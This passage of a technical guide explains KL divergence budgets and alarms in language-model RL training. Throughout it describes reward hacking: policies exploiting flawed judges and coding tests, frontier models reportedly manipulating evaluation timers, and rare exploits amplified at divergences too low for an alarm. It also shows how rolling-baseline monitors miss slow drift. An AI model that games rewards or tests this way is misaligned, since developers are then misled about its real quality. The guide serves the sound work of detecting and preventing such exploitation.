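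The fitted peak can be quite inaccurate. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the true reward is 1.38 at 4 nats and 2.09 at 25 nats. If a developer fitted the line to these two points and the second measurement was 5% too high, the estimated peak would move from 55 to 80 nats. More checkpoints reduce this error, and two or three runs with different random seeds show how large it is.

The budget doesn't need to be exact, because true reward changes little near its peak. If the policy beats the reference 70% of the time at the peak, it would win about 69% of the time at half that divergence. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the two policies.

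A reasonable rule is to set the budget at half the lowest peak found in the calibration runs. If three runs put the peak at 40, 55 and 80 nats, the budget would be 20 nats. By the formula, this would keep 91% of the possible gain if the true peak is at 55 nats and 85% if it is at 80. Developers may want a lower budget if the policy might learn dangerous exploits, because the average true reward can still be rising when a rare, harmful behaviour first appears.

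During the full run, developers should collect fresh judgments once or twice before the run reaches the budget and again when it does. If the measured true reward is well below the calibration curve, they should stop early. *EvalStop* (2026), a scheduling system for clusters that run many training jobs, also stops a job early, after k consecutive declines in an evaluation score, and keeps the best checkpoint. The value of k matters because evaluations are noisy. If the true reward were constant and each score varied at random, any three scores in a row would fall twice one time in six, and any four would fall three times one time in 24. Over a long run, a k of 2 would almost certainly stop training because of noise alone.

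Developers should recalibrate the budget whenever they change the reward model, the preference data or the algorithm, because each can move the peak. A new starting model may also need a new budget. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested training with a bonus for randomness instead of a KL penalty. Its 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at divergences where models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters did not immediately collapse. Until there is better evidence that budgets transfer between model sizes, developers should treat a budget set on a small policy as provisional and check it with fresh judgments on the large one.

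All the fitted curves above come from preference-based rewards. Developers can use the same calibration procedure when the reward comes from automatic checks, such as checking maths answers or running software tests, but they have less reason to expect a single smooth peak. The true reward may keep rising for hundreds of nats if the check is sound, or drop suddenly once the policy learns to exploit it.

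## Reading the divergence curve during a training run

A KL budget sets the point at which developers stop or review a run. Before then, they have to judge from the logs whether the policy is improving, exploiting the reward or broken. The KL curve helps mainly when read alongside other plots, because a good run and a bad run can produce the same curve.

### What to plot

The plot of **divergence against training step** should show the total per response, measured from the original reference. According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, the divergence in a well-tuned run with a KL penalty usually grows quickly at first and then slowly. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so an accelerating curve is normal in those runs.

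Bai and colleagues found that plotting proxy reward against the square root of the divergence gives close to a straight line, which makes a change of slope easy to see. If the line gets steeper, the policy has found a way to gain reward with less divergence than before. However, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a study of PPO with 7-billion-parameter models, reports that the linear relationship looked weak for smaller models.

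To see how divergence varies across prompts, developers can plot the median and the 95th percentile, and list the ten prompts with the highest divergence. The list is unreliable if each prompt has only one response. Suppose the log-ratio of one response has a standard deviation of 3.6 nats, as in the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, and every prompt has the same true divergence. The highest of 512 prompts would still appear about 11 nats above the average by chance. With 16 responses per prompt, the gap would be less than 3 nats. It's worth sampling the highest prompts again before drawing conclusions from them.

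When divergence is plotted by token position, a rise confined to the first twenty tokens suggests that responses have a new opening, such as a compliment on the question. A rise at every position suggests a change of style or language. The averages at late positions include only the longer responses, so they describe a different set of responses from the averages at early positions.

The share of responses that reach the length limit belongs on the same plot as the divergence curve. von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, writes that changes in length often precede more obvious failures by hundreds of steps. He suggests investigating if mean length moves more than 30% from the starting model's, a rule of thumb from practice rather than an experimental result. Length can move in either direction when training fails. *Secrets of RLHF* found that collapsed policies wrote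 longer responses, while *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) lists shorter responses and incomplete sentences among the signs of collapse.

**Entropy.** This is the average of −log p(y) over the policy's responses, and it measures how varied they are. The divergence is the difference between two such averages:

KL(p ‖ q) = E[−log q(y)] − E[−log p(y)].

The first term measures how improbable the policy's text is under the reference, and the second is the policy's entropy. The divergence can therefore grow because the policy's text becomes less probable under the reference, because its responses become less varied, or both. In the earlier two-token example, the first term stays at 0.693 nats and the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.325, so the whole divergence of 0.368 comes from lost variety. If a policy started writing random characters, the first term would rise, and the entropy might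 rise too.

Neither a rise nor a fall in entropy is a reliable sign of a healthy run. The collapsed policies in *Secrets of RLHF* wrote more predictable text, but in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, entropy tended to rise in the overoptimised runs and fall in the stable ones.

For an **independent quality score**, people or a model that plays no part in the reward should periodically compare the policy's responses with the reference's on a fixed set of held-out prompts. This plot is the most expensive to produce, but it is the only one that measures quality.

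### An invented run

The numbers below are invented. Suppose a policy is learning to answer cooking questions, and its reward model gives too much credit for length. The proxy reward is the policy's gain in reward-model score over the reference, and the win rate is how often an independent judge prefers the policy's answer to the reference's.

| Divergence (nats) | Square root | Proxy reward | Reward per √nat | Win rate |
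|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 61% |
| 12 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.43 | 66% |
| 25 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 0.44 | 64% |
| 45 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 0.43 | 55% |

The proxy reward stays near 0.44 per √nat throughout, and the divergence rises smoothly. The point where the answers start to get worse is visible only in the win rate, not in either training curve.

Even the win rate gives a late warning if developers use it carelessly. With 400 comparisons per checkpoint, its standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so the fall from 66% to 64% could easily be noise. The first clear drop would appear at 45 nats, when the policy has already lost most of its advantage over the reference.

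Comparing checkpoints directly with each other can give an earlier warning. Between 12 and 25 nats, the proxy reward rises by 0.7 points. On the usual scale, a rise of that size means people should prefer the later answer about 67% of the time. If the judge prefers it only half the time, 400 comparisons are more than enough to show the gap. The developer would then know at 25 nats that the extra reward did not reflect better answers, and could go back to the 12-nat checkpoint and correct the reward model.

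### How often to measure quality

Exploitation can spread quickly once it starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against an AI judge that they had deliberately flawed by adding a bonus of 0.5 for a feature such as particular words or self-praise. They logged the judge's score without the bonus separately.

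The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight setups. In those six, the total score kept climbing while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. In five of the six, it rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps, so a developer who measured quality every 200 steps could have missed most of the change.

The onset of exploitation in one run is also a poor guide to its onset in the next. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems and found that the onset depended on the training recipe, chance, and how often the starting model already exploited the tests.

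If exploitation is already common at the start, it can take over in very few updates. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the tests accepted 69.5% of the starting model's responses, and 56.2% of the accepted responses were exploits. After 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses each, the tests accepted 99.4% of responses, but the share of all responses that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five random seeds gave the same pattern.

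A reasonable schedule is to measure quality each time the square root of the divergence rises by 0.5, and at least every 50 steps. The step limit is needed because a policy can start exploiting the reward while its divergence barely changes.

### A documented case

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) reported a case in which exploitation began at a very low divergence. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward that counted words, case citations and legal jargon but did not depend on whether the answer was correct. The penalty weight β was 0.02. The table covers three checkpoints from the first tenth of the run.

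| Step | Logged divergence | Proxy reward | Correct answers, out of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 42 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 37 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 28 |

The divergence grew nearly eightfold while accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. If the logged figure is an average per token, as is common with GRPO, the total at step 45 was about 1 to 2 nats per response, so a budget of 20 nats would not have stopped the run.

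The early fall in accuracy is only about two standard errors, which would be weak evidence by itself, but the rest of the run confirms the decline. On a separate set of 320 questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% before training to 7.2% after it, and the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

Responses averaged 136 tokens at step 5 and 250 in the second half of the run, against a limit of 256. The prompt required the answer at the end, so responses probably filled the limit with legal prose and were cut off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the policy also learned to avoid committing to an answer, because they did not test it with a higher limit. They also trained with only one random seed.

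Their case also shows why the quality score has to be independent of the reward. They designed a separate score to detect responses that merely looked lawyerly, but built it from the same three features as the reward, and in practice it depended almost entirely on length. By the end of training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer separated good responses from bad ones.

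### Common patterns and what to check

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump in divergence | Unusual batch; responses reaching the length limit; measurement fault; collapse | See whether it lasts beyond a few batches, then read samples and compare estimators |
| Steady growth with rising independent quality | Normal learning | Continue, and keep measuring quality up to the budget |
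| Growth with flat proxy reward | Learning rate too high; reward already at its maximum; penalty that does not work | Check the reward's spread within each group and the size of each update |
| Growth confined to a few prompts | Exploit or new skill specific to one topic; faulty prompts | Sample those prompts again and read the responses |
| Flat divergence with a jump in proxy reward | Cheap exploit; changed scorer; easier prompts | Rescore saved responses with the current scorer, then read the highest-scoring new ones |
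| Falling divergence | Penalty pulling the policy back after reward levels off; collapse | Read samples and check the independent score |

**Sudden jumps** are often harmless. *EP-GRPO* (2026), which introduces a variant of GRPO for reasoning, reports occasional spikes in divergence on unusual or difficult reasoning patterns. The divergence did not keep growing afterwards, and the variant achieved higher average rewards than ordinary GRPO.

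In *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025), the divergence fluctuated after responses began to hit a limit of 2,048 tokens, then settled. The responses became shorter and more accurate, probably because the reward included terms that discouraged excessive length and repetition. Sahoo and Shenk's policy also reached its length limit, but it stayed at the limit because their reward kept favoring longer responses. Reaching the limit is therefore a reason to check the reward, but it doesn't by itself show that the run is failing.

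**Divergence that grows while reward stays flat** means the policy is changing without improving on anything that training measures. If every response already earns the maximum reward, only the KL penalty should still move a policy trained with GRPO. Continued growth then suggests that the penalty is in the wrong place or that other loss terms are moving the weights.

**Divergence that grows on only a few prompts** barely changes the average, so developers have to look at how divergence varies across prompts. Grouping the affected prompts by topic can help distinguish an exploit from a real skill. For example, large changes on every prompt about medication might mean that the policy has learned either to check doses or to refuse.

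**A flat divergence with a jump in reward** is the most urgent pattern in the table, because a KL alarm will not catch it. Developers can quickly check whether the scorer changed by rescoring a saved set of old responses. If the scores are the same as before, the policy or the mix of prompts has changed.

**A falling divergence** can be normal or a sign of a problem. It is normal when the policy has gained most of the available reward and the penalty begins to pull it back toward the reference policy. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al.) found that this usually happened in the second half of training in PPO runs with a penalty weight of 0.04.

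The divergence can fall while the model's output is still broken. The blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write 20-character summaries of Reddit posts, with a reward that depended only on how close the length was to 20. The model began filling its 256-token limit with random numbers, and the divergence jumped. Every response in a group then had the same length and the same reward, so only the KL penalty was left to train the model. The divergence fell back to about 0.05 and stayed there, while the output remained nonsense.

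A reading of 0.05 is less reassuring if it is an average per token, because the total over 256 tokens is then about 13 nats. The average can be low because, after the first few digits of a long string, the reference also gives more digits a high probability, and the log-ratios shrink. A plot by token position would probably have shown most of the remaining divergence at the start of the response. The spread of rewards within each group, which went flat at the collapse, is another useful warning.

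### Setting alarm thresholds

An alarm can use a fixed limit or compare each reading with the run's recent history. A fixed limit is best supported when it comes from a calibration run on the same reward, because it then marks a divergence at which true reward had stopped rising in that run. Limits from other sources have much less evidence to support them.

Von Csefalvay's sample code warns when the divergence exceeds 0.5, but it applies that limit to whichever of several logged quantities it finds, including PPO's total per response, GRPO's average and the divergence from the previous policy. These quantities are on very different scales, so the warning could appear within the first few steps of a healthy run, or fail to appear when a run collapses.

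Comparing the current divergence with its recent values requires no calibration. *KL divergence explosion* documents an alarm in a monitoring tool that does this. The alarm calculates the mean and standard deviation of the divergence over the last 100 steps. It issues a warning when the current reading is more than 3 standard deviations above the mean and a critical alert at 4.5.

If the readings are normally distributed around a constant level, a threshold of 3 standard deviations gives one or two false warnings per 1,000 steps. Real readings have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so false warnings will be more frequent. The documentation suggests raising the threshold to 5 for runs whose divergence is naturally uneven. Requiring two or three high readings in a row also filters out single odd batches.

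The method's main weakness is that it can miss slow drift. The documentation warns that a rolling baseline rises along with the divergence, so the alarm may never go off. If the divergence rises steadily by a nats per step, the current reading is about 50a above the mean of the last 100, and the standard deviation of those 100 readings is about 29a. The ratio is 1.7 whatever the value of a, which is below the alarm's threshold of 3, so even a constant gain of 5 nats per step would never set it off. If the divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, the ratio is still at most about 2.2 once the window has filled.

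The tool can instead freeze the baseline after the first 100 steps. This catches drift, but the divergence rises in nearly every useful run, so the alarm will eventually go off in healthy runs too. A frozen baseline is a fixed limit that depends on how noisy the first 100 steps were.

It makes sense to use a rolling baseline to catch sudden faults and a calibrated budget to catch slow growth. An alarm from the baseline should trigger an inspection, and exceeding the budget should trigger a pause. The documentation recommends responding to an alarm by immediately reducing the learning rate or raising the penalty, and possibly returning to an earlier checkpoint. That may be right for a collapse, but reading twenty responses first takes only a few minutes and avoids disrupting a healthy run because of one odd batch. If checkpoints are saved frequently, less training is lost when the fault turns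 out to be real.

Neither alarm measures exploitation directly. The tool's documentation describes an explosion in divergence as "usually the prelude to reward hacking" but gives no data on how often this is true. In Sahoo and Shenk's run, accuracy was already falling at a divergence that would be negligible under a typical budget.

### Similar readings in different runs

The best evidence against a universal threshold comes from *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. In its runs with an entropy bonus, the 1B and 6.9B Pythia models did not immediately collapse at divergences that came with severe overoptimisation in the 2.8B model.

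Oddly, the middle-sized model did worst. Each configuration used only one random seed, and the paper acknowledges that chance could explain part of the pattern. But the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised at all six bonus weights tested, so one unlucky run doesn't fully explain the result.

The paper also tracked the divergence between successive versions of the policy. This stayed bounded in the runs with a KL penalty but kept increasing in the runs with the randomness bonus, including some that looked well behaved early on. Growing updates may therefore be an early warning. Bounded updates don't guarantee a good outcome, because they also occurred in runs that eventually overoptimised when their KL penalty was too weak.

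A high or rising divergence can also be a false alarm. In the unpenalised OLMo-2 7B run that Lambert calls healthy, the divergence rose along with the score from an automatic check. The run trained a base model directly with GRPO, without a demonstration stage, for about a million responses. A base model's output has to change a lot for it to learn to reason and to answer in the required format, so an alarm set for ordinary RLHF might have stopped the run needlessly. The evidence that the model improved is its training reward, which is more convincing when it comes from an automatic check than from a reward model.

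A run that starts well can still collapse later. *Learning to Present* (2026) trained a model to make slides with GRPO and no KL penalty. The policy collapsed when training was extended to 1,000 steps, and the paper concluded that clipping alone was not enough for a run of that length.

Training can improve responses significantly while the divergence stays almost at zero, as *Secrets of RLHF* reports for a penalty weight of 0.05. According to von Csefalvay's guide, a divergence near zero is a sign that the penalty is too strong, but developers should check the quality score before they weaken the penalty for that reason.

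### Divergence as a warning of forgetting

A high divergence may also mean that the policy is losing skills it had before training, even if it isn't exploiting the reward. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then testing each resulting model on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the old ability, even without a KL penalty.

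The best predictor of forgetting the researchers found was the forward KL, measured on the new task. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes comes from a small image classifier. They first trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. In the language models, the R² was 0.71, and they attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating the divergence and the accuracy.

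Developers usually log the reverse KL, which predicted forgetting in the image classifier nearly as well as the forward KL did, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of how much the weights had changed reached only 0.34 to 0.58. The ordinary KL curve may therefore be a useful warning of forgetting, but this comparison comes from a small classifier and may not carry over to language models.

The researchers explain the advantage of reinforcement learning by its sampling. The policy learns from its own responses, so it tends to make correct responses it already gives more likely instead of imitating unfamiliar ones. Suppose a fraction w of the reference's answers to a problem are correct, and the trained policy p is always correct. Their proof implies that

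KL(p ‖ q) = log(1/w) + KL(p ‖ q⁺),

where q⁺ is the reference restricted to its correct answers. The first term is the least divergence that perfect accuracy requires. The second measures how much the policy's correct answers differ from the reference's correct answers.

For tasks with automatic checks, the reference's success rate provides a benchmark for divergence. If the reference solves a problem 25% of the time, perfect accuracy requires only 1.4 nats. If the policy's divergence on that problem is 40 nats, the other 38.6 come from changes such as longer reasoning or a different style. Those changes may have helped the policy find the answer, but any unnecessary drift would also be among them.

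*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did. Across two small language models, three training methods and three tasks, the correlation between forward KL and the loss of other skills was 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line. The paper estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so noise may explain some of the difference.

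Comparing divergence between tasks can be misleading. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO on an arithmetic game reached a divergence of 70.6 and lost no accuracy on other tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on its own correct answers to exam questions, reached only 3.0 but lost 14 percentage points of accuracy on other tasks. Within each task, GRPO had lower divergence and caused less forgetting than the two supervised methods, but the supervised method with the higher divergence sometimes caused less forgetting than the other.

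Removing the KL penalty also made little difference to forgetting in most of that paper's GRPO runs, so a stronger penalty may not restore skills that a model is losing. A rising divergence is a good reason to rerun a few benchmarks of older skills, such as coding or following instructions, because they measure forgetting directly.

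## Exploitation that costs little divergence

A policy can exploit its reward in every response and still stay close to the reference if the reference occasionally does the same. Suppose 1% of the reference's solutions to coding problems pass the tests without solving the problem. If training makes the policy produce only these solutions, without changing their relative probabilities, the divergence is log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, which averages 0.0046 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. This is below the 20-nat budget from the calibration example, so that budget would not stop the run.

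### The cost of amplifying a rare behaviour

The chain rule gives a lower bound on the cost. Picture the policy choosing a response in two steps: first whether to show the behaviour, then which response of that kind to write. The total divergence is the divergence of the first choice plus the average divergence of the second, which can't be negative. If the behaviour has probability ε under the reference and p under the policy, then

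KL ≥ p · log(p/ε) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

The two sides are equal when training changes only how often the behaviour occurs. The bound also holds for a divergence averaged over prompts, with ε and p as average rates. The table gives the minimum divergence in nats.

| Rate under the reference | Raised to 10% | Raised to 50% | Raised to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 1.61 | 4.61 |
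| 1 in 10,000 | 0.60 | 3.91 | 9.21 |
| 1 in a million | 1.06 | 6.21 | 13.8 |

An exploit that appears in one in a million of the reference policy's responses would almost certainly be absent from a sample of 1,000, yet training can raise its rate to one in ten with a KL divergence as low as 1.06 nats.

Published exploit rates imply similarly small minimum divergences. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, one DeepSeek model has an exploit rate of 0.6% and the other 13.9%. Going from the first rate to the second requires only 0.31 nats, although the actual divergence between the two models is surely much larger. In the *Verifier Errors in RLVR* experiment described earlier, exploits rose from about 39% of responses to 97%, which requires only 0.80 nats.

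A small amount of bad training data can give a model its starting rate of exploitation. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a coding environment that records both whether the tests pass and whether the mathematics is right. They found that models learned to exploit when as little as 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained exploits, and that the behaviour resurfaced in later reinforcement learning.

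Raising correct proofs from 1% of responses to 100% also produces a divergence of 4.6 nats. The divergence therefore detects behaviour that was rare under the reference, whether or not it is harmful. Outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data may still be common enough under the reference for training to amplify them with little divergence.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves a stronger result for automatic tests. It compares a case in which every response that passes is correct with one in which some passing responses are exploits. The rewards are the same in both, so the prompts, responses, probabilities and gradients recorded during training have the same distribution, as does any divergence calculated from them. No alarm that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases. A person can add the missing information by reading the responses and judging whether they are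 correct.

### What the penalty does prevent

The same bound shows why a KL penalty works well against gibberish. Rearranging it gives

p ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/ε).

If the reference policy writes some kind of text with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference can write it in at most about 1% of its responses.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that Starling, an open reward model with 7 billion parameters, would score highly. The best sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under a Llama chat model. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like the chat model would have a divergence of 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by only 0.026. A policy with the same divergence could instead produce only the best one in 630,000 of the chat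 model's ordinary responses.

Training experiments also support the penalty. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained language models against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The reference policy's true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The researchers chose the penalty weight using the true reward, which developers normally can't do.

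KL also has an advantage over some simpler measures of distance, such as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of responses. A limit of 0.01 on total variation distance would let the policy write any response 1% of the time, however improbable that response was under the reference. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under such a limit the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy reward, which is a bad property when the proxy is wrong.

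### When rare errors are enormous

The KL divergence added by making a response more likely grows only with the logarithm of the response's rarity. If some very rare responses have enormous rewards, a policy can greatly increase its average reward by writing them occasionally, while diverging little from the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy writes a response with a reward of at least R with probability R⁻². One response in 10¹² then has a reward of at least a million. Moving 0.1% of the policy's probability onto those responses adds about 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²), or 0.02 nats, to the KL divergence and raises the average reward by at least 1,000. If the probability were e⁻ᴿ instead, equally rare responses would have rewards of about 28, and the same shift would raise the average reward by about 0.03.

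With the first kind of reward, going further into the tail produces the same gain with even less divergence. Moving one millionth of the probability onto rewards of at least 10⁹ also raises the expected reward by 1,000, but adds only 0.00003 nats of KL divergence.

Kwa and colleagues prove this in general. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. For any such reward, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a divergence as close to zero as you like. To construct it, move a probability of c/t onto responses with rewards above t. This gains about c. Writing F(t) for the reference's probability of such responses, the cost is at most about

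(c/t) · log(1/F(t)).

When the tail is heavy, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence required shrinks to zero as t increases. Limiting the divergence also limits the average reward if the tail is light, which is why the square-root bound on the gain required very high rewards to be rare.

If the extreme rewards come from errors, and the true reward has a light tail, such a policy ends up with no more true reward than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though the theorem implies less damage than the name may suggest. In the example, 99.9% of responses are unchanged, so average quality hardly falls, and the harm depends on what the other 0.1% do. The policy can also learn to give these responses only if training samples them, and a run of ten million samples will almost never include a response with a probability of 10⁻¹². Kwa and colleagues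 note that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

They also prove that the penalty works as developers intend under some conditions. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the true reward without limit.

But real errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only on responses within one standard deviation of average quality. If the errors are large enough, nearly all the highest proxy scores go to these middling responses, and stronger optimisation can't push the true reward past one standard deviation above average. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation, although they acknowledge that the reward models in that study may have had heavier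 tails.

### How heavy are the tails in practice?

Kwa and colleagues tested Starling and a smaller, 1.4-billion-parameter reward model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences from the Llama chat model with Starling. Most of the score distributions looked close to a bell curve, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They conclude that the errors in the scores are probably light-tailed too, because a sum is rarely light-tailed when its parts are heavy-tailed.

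This is mildly reassuring for similar reward models. But 16,000 samples give little information about one-in-a-million responses, and the search for high-scoring sequences covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

Pass-or-fail tests can't produce heavy-tailed rewards, because the reward never exceeds 1, but training on them can still amplify exploits with little divergence. Suppose the reference policy solves a hard problem honestly once in 1,000 attempts and passes the tests with an exploit once in 100. Both earn the same reward, so the optimal KL-penalised policy keeps them in the same proportion for any β, and about 91% of its passing responses are exploits. The KL divergence of a policy that always exploits can be as little as 4.6 nats, while that of a policy that always solves the problem honestly is at least 6.9.

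Agent tasks may have unbounded rewards. If the reward is a program's speedup, an agent can get a nearly unlimited score by making the timer read almost zero. *EvalSafetyGap* cites reports from METR, which evaluates AI models, of frontier models manipulating evaluation timers. Some rewards are also heavy-tailed without cheating, and Kwa and colleagues give trading profits as an example. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but a trading agent then has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

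### Varying the penalty weight

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes training four open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on coding problems whose automatic checks had deliberate weaknesses. The prompts described the weaknesses and told the models not to use them. The researchers tried KL penalty weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and every model learned to exploit the checks at most of these weights. In one run, a 32-billion-parameter model learned to exploit them and later stopped. In a further sweep that included a weight of 0.1, the same model learned to exploit the checks faster at lower weights, so the penalty had some effect.

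All these weights are small compared with the 4 points the models earned for passing the tests. Even at a β of 0.1, the optimal-policy formula multiplies the odds of a passing response by exp(40). Normalising rewards within each group changes the exponent, but the multiplier is still very large.

An exploit that starts in 1% of responses would stay below 10% only if the multiplier stayed below 11, which requires a β of about 1.7. The same multiplier would apply to legitimate solutions, so a penalty strong enough to contain the exploit would also prevent most of the learning.

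Exploitation is easy in this setting because the prompts describe the weaknesses. In a second setting, Golechha and colleagues removed the descriptions and instead fine-tuned the models on synthetic documents about the weaknesses. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned models exploited the checks very rarely, and the original models never did. After reinforcement learning without a penalty, both Olmo models exploited the checks reliably, but neither of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did. Training can therefore amplify a very rare exploit, but it doesn't always.

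The KL penalty also had little effect on exploitation when the reward came from an AI judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Exploitation was similar at every weight, according to a stronger judge that wasn't used in training.

### Similar actions, different outcomes

An agent can choose nearly the same actions as the reference policy and still produce very different outcomes. In one experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients under a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that exploited this flaw gave only slightly less insulin than the reference, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. The researchers prove that almost any penalty based on the average difference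 between action distributions can fail this way. For each such penalty, they construct a task in which a policy improves the penalised proxy reward while the true reward falls.

Part of the problem is that averaging can hide a large total divergence. If each dose adds 0.01 nats and an episode has 2,000 doses, the total is 20 nats, which is enough to make an outcome routine even if the reference reaches it only once in 480 million episodes. The total divergence over an episode does limit how much the outcomes can change, because the environment's contribution cancels, as it did for the search engine's text.

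Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising the difference between the two policies' occupancy measures, which are the distributions of states and actions that each policy visits. This changes nothing for a chatbot that writes a single response, because the tokens it chooses are also the outcome.

They also replace KL with the χ² divergence,

χ²(p ‖ q) = E[p/q] − 1,

where the average is over what the policy p does. KL takes the logarithm of each ratio before averaging, so it is much less sensitive to very large ratios. Making a 1% behaviour universal gives a KL of 4.6 nats and a χ² of 99. In the example with rewards of a million, the KL was 0.02 nats, but the χ² is about a million. The χ² stays at a million when the policy moves less probability onto rewards of 10⁹, so going further into the tail is no longer cheaper.

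Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r over the reference's behaviour. Measuring gains in standard deviations under the reference, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

For example, suppose 10% of the reference's programs are correct, 1% are exploits that pass the tests, and the rest fail. The correlation between passing and being correct is 0.95. A policy that always exploits has a proxy gain of 2.84, but the subtracted term is 3.16, so this objective ranks the policy below the reference. A policy that returns only passing programs, in their original proportions, has the same proxy gain but a subtracted term of 0.90. Its true reward must be at least 2 standard deviations above the reference's.

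The guarantee concerns average true reward, so it allows exploits to become common. In the earlier hard-problem example, the policy whose passing responses were 91% exploits also satisfies the guarantee, because honest solutions rose from 0.1% to 9% of all responses.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with each penalty at its best weight. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

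| Training | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Insulin | Toy grid world | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
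| χ² on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

On the insulin task, penalties on actions did no better than the reference, while penalties on visits did almost as well as training on the true reward. Switching from KL to χ² made much less difference there than switching from actions to visits, though it helped considerably in the toy grid world. For language models, the evidence for χ² is weak, because its advantage over KL was 0.13 and the standard deviation across the KL runs was 0.27.

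The method is also harder to use. Developers have to train a second network to estimate how the visits differ, and in some tasks no policy can raise the guaranteed gain above zero, even though a better policy exists.

Limiting χ² can also fail when the reward has a very heavy tail. If the probability of a reward of at least R falls as R⁻¹·⁵, a policy can raise its expected reward by any amount while χ² stays close to zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that penalties on the Rényi divergence, which at order 2 equals log(1 + χ²), keep the reward finite for some heavy tails where a KL limit fails. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, these penalties also kept the proxy closer to a gold reward than a KL penalty did. The guarantee covers tails that fall roughly as exp(−Rᶿ)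 for some positive θ, so it excludes power laws such as R⁻².

All these penalties depend on having a good reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) addresses cases where developers don't have one. Its method has people compare the policy's behaviour with the reference's, and uses their answers to correct the reward itself.

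### Staying close to an imitator

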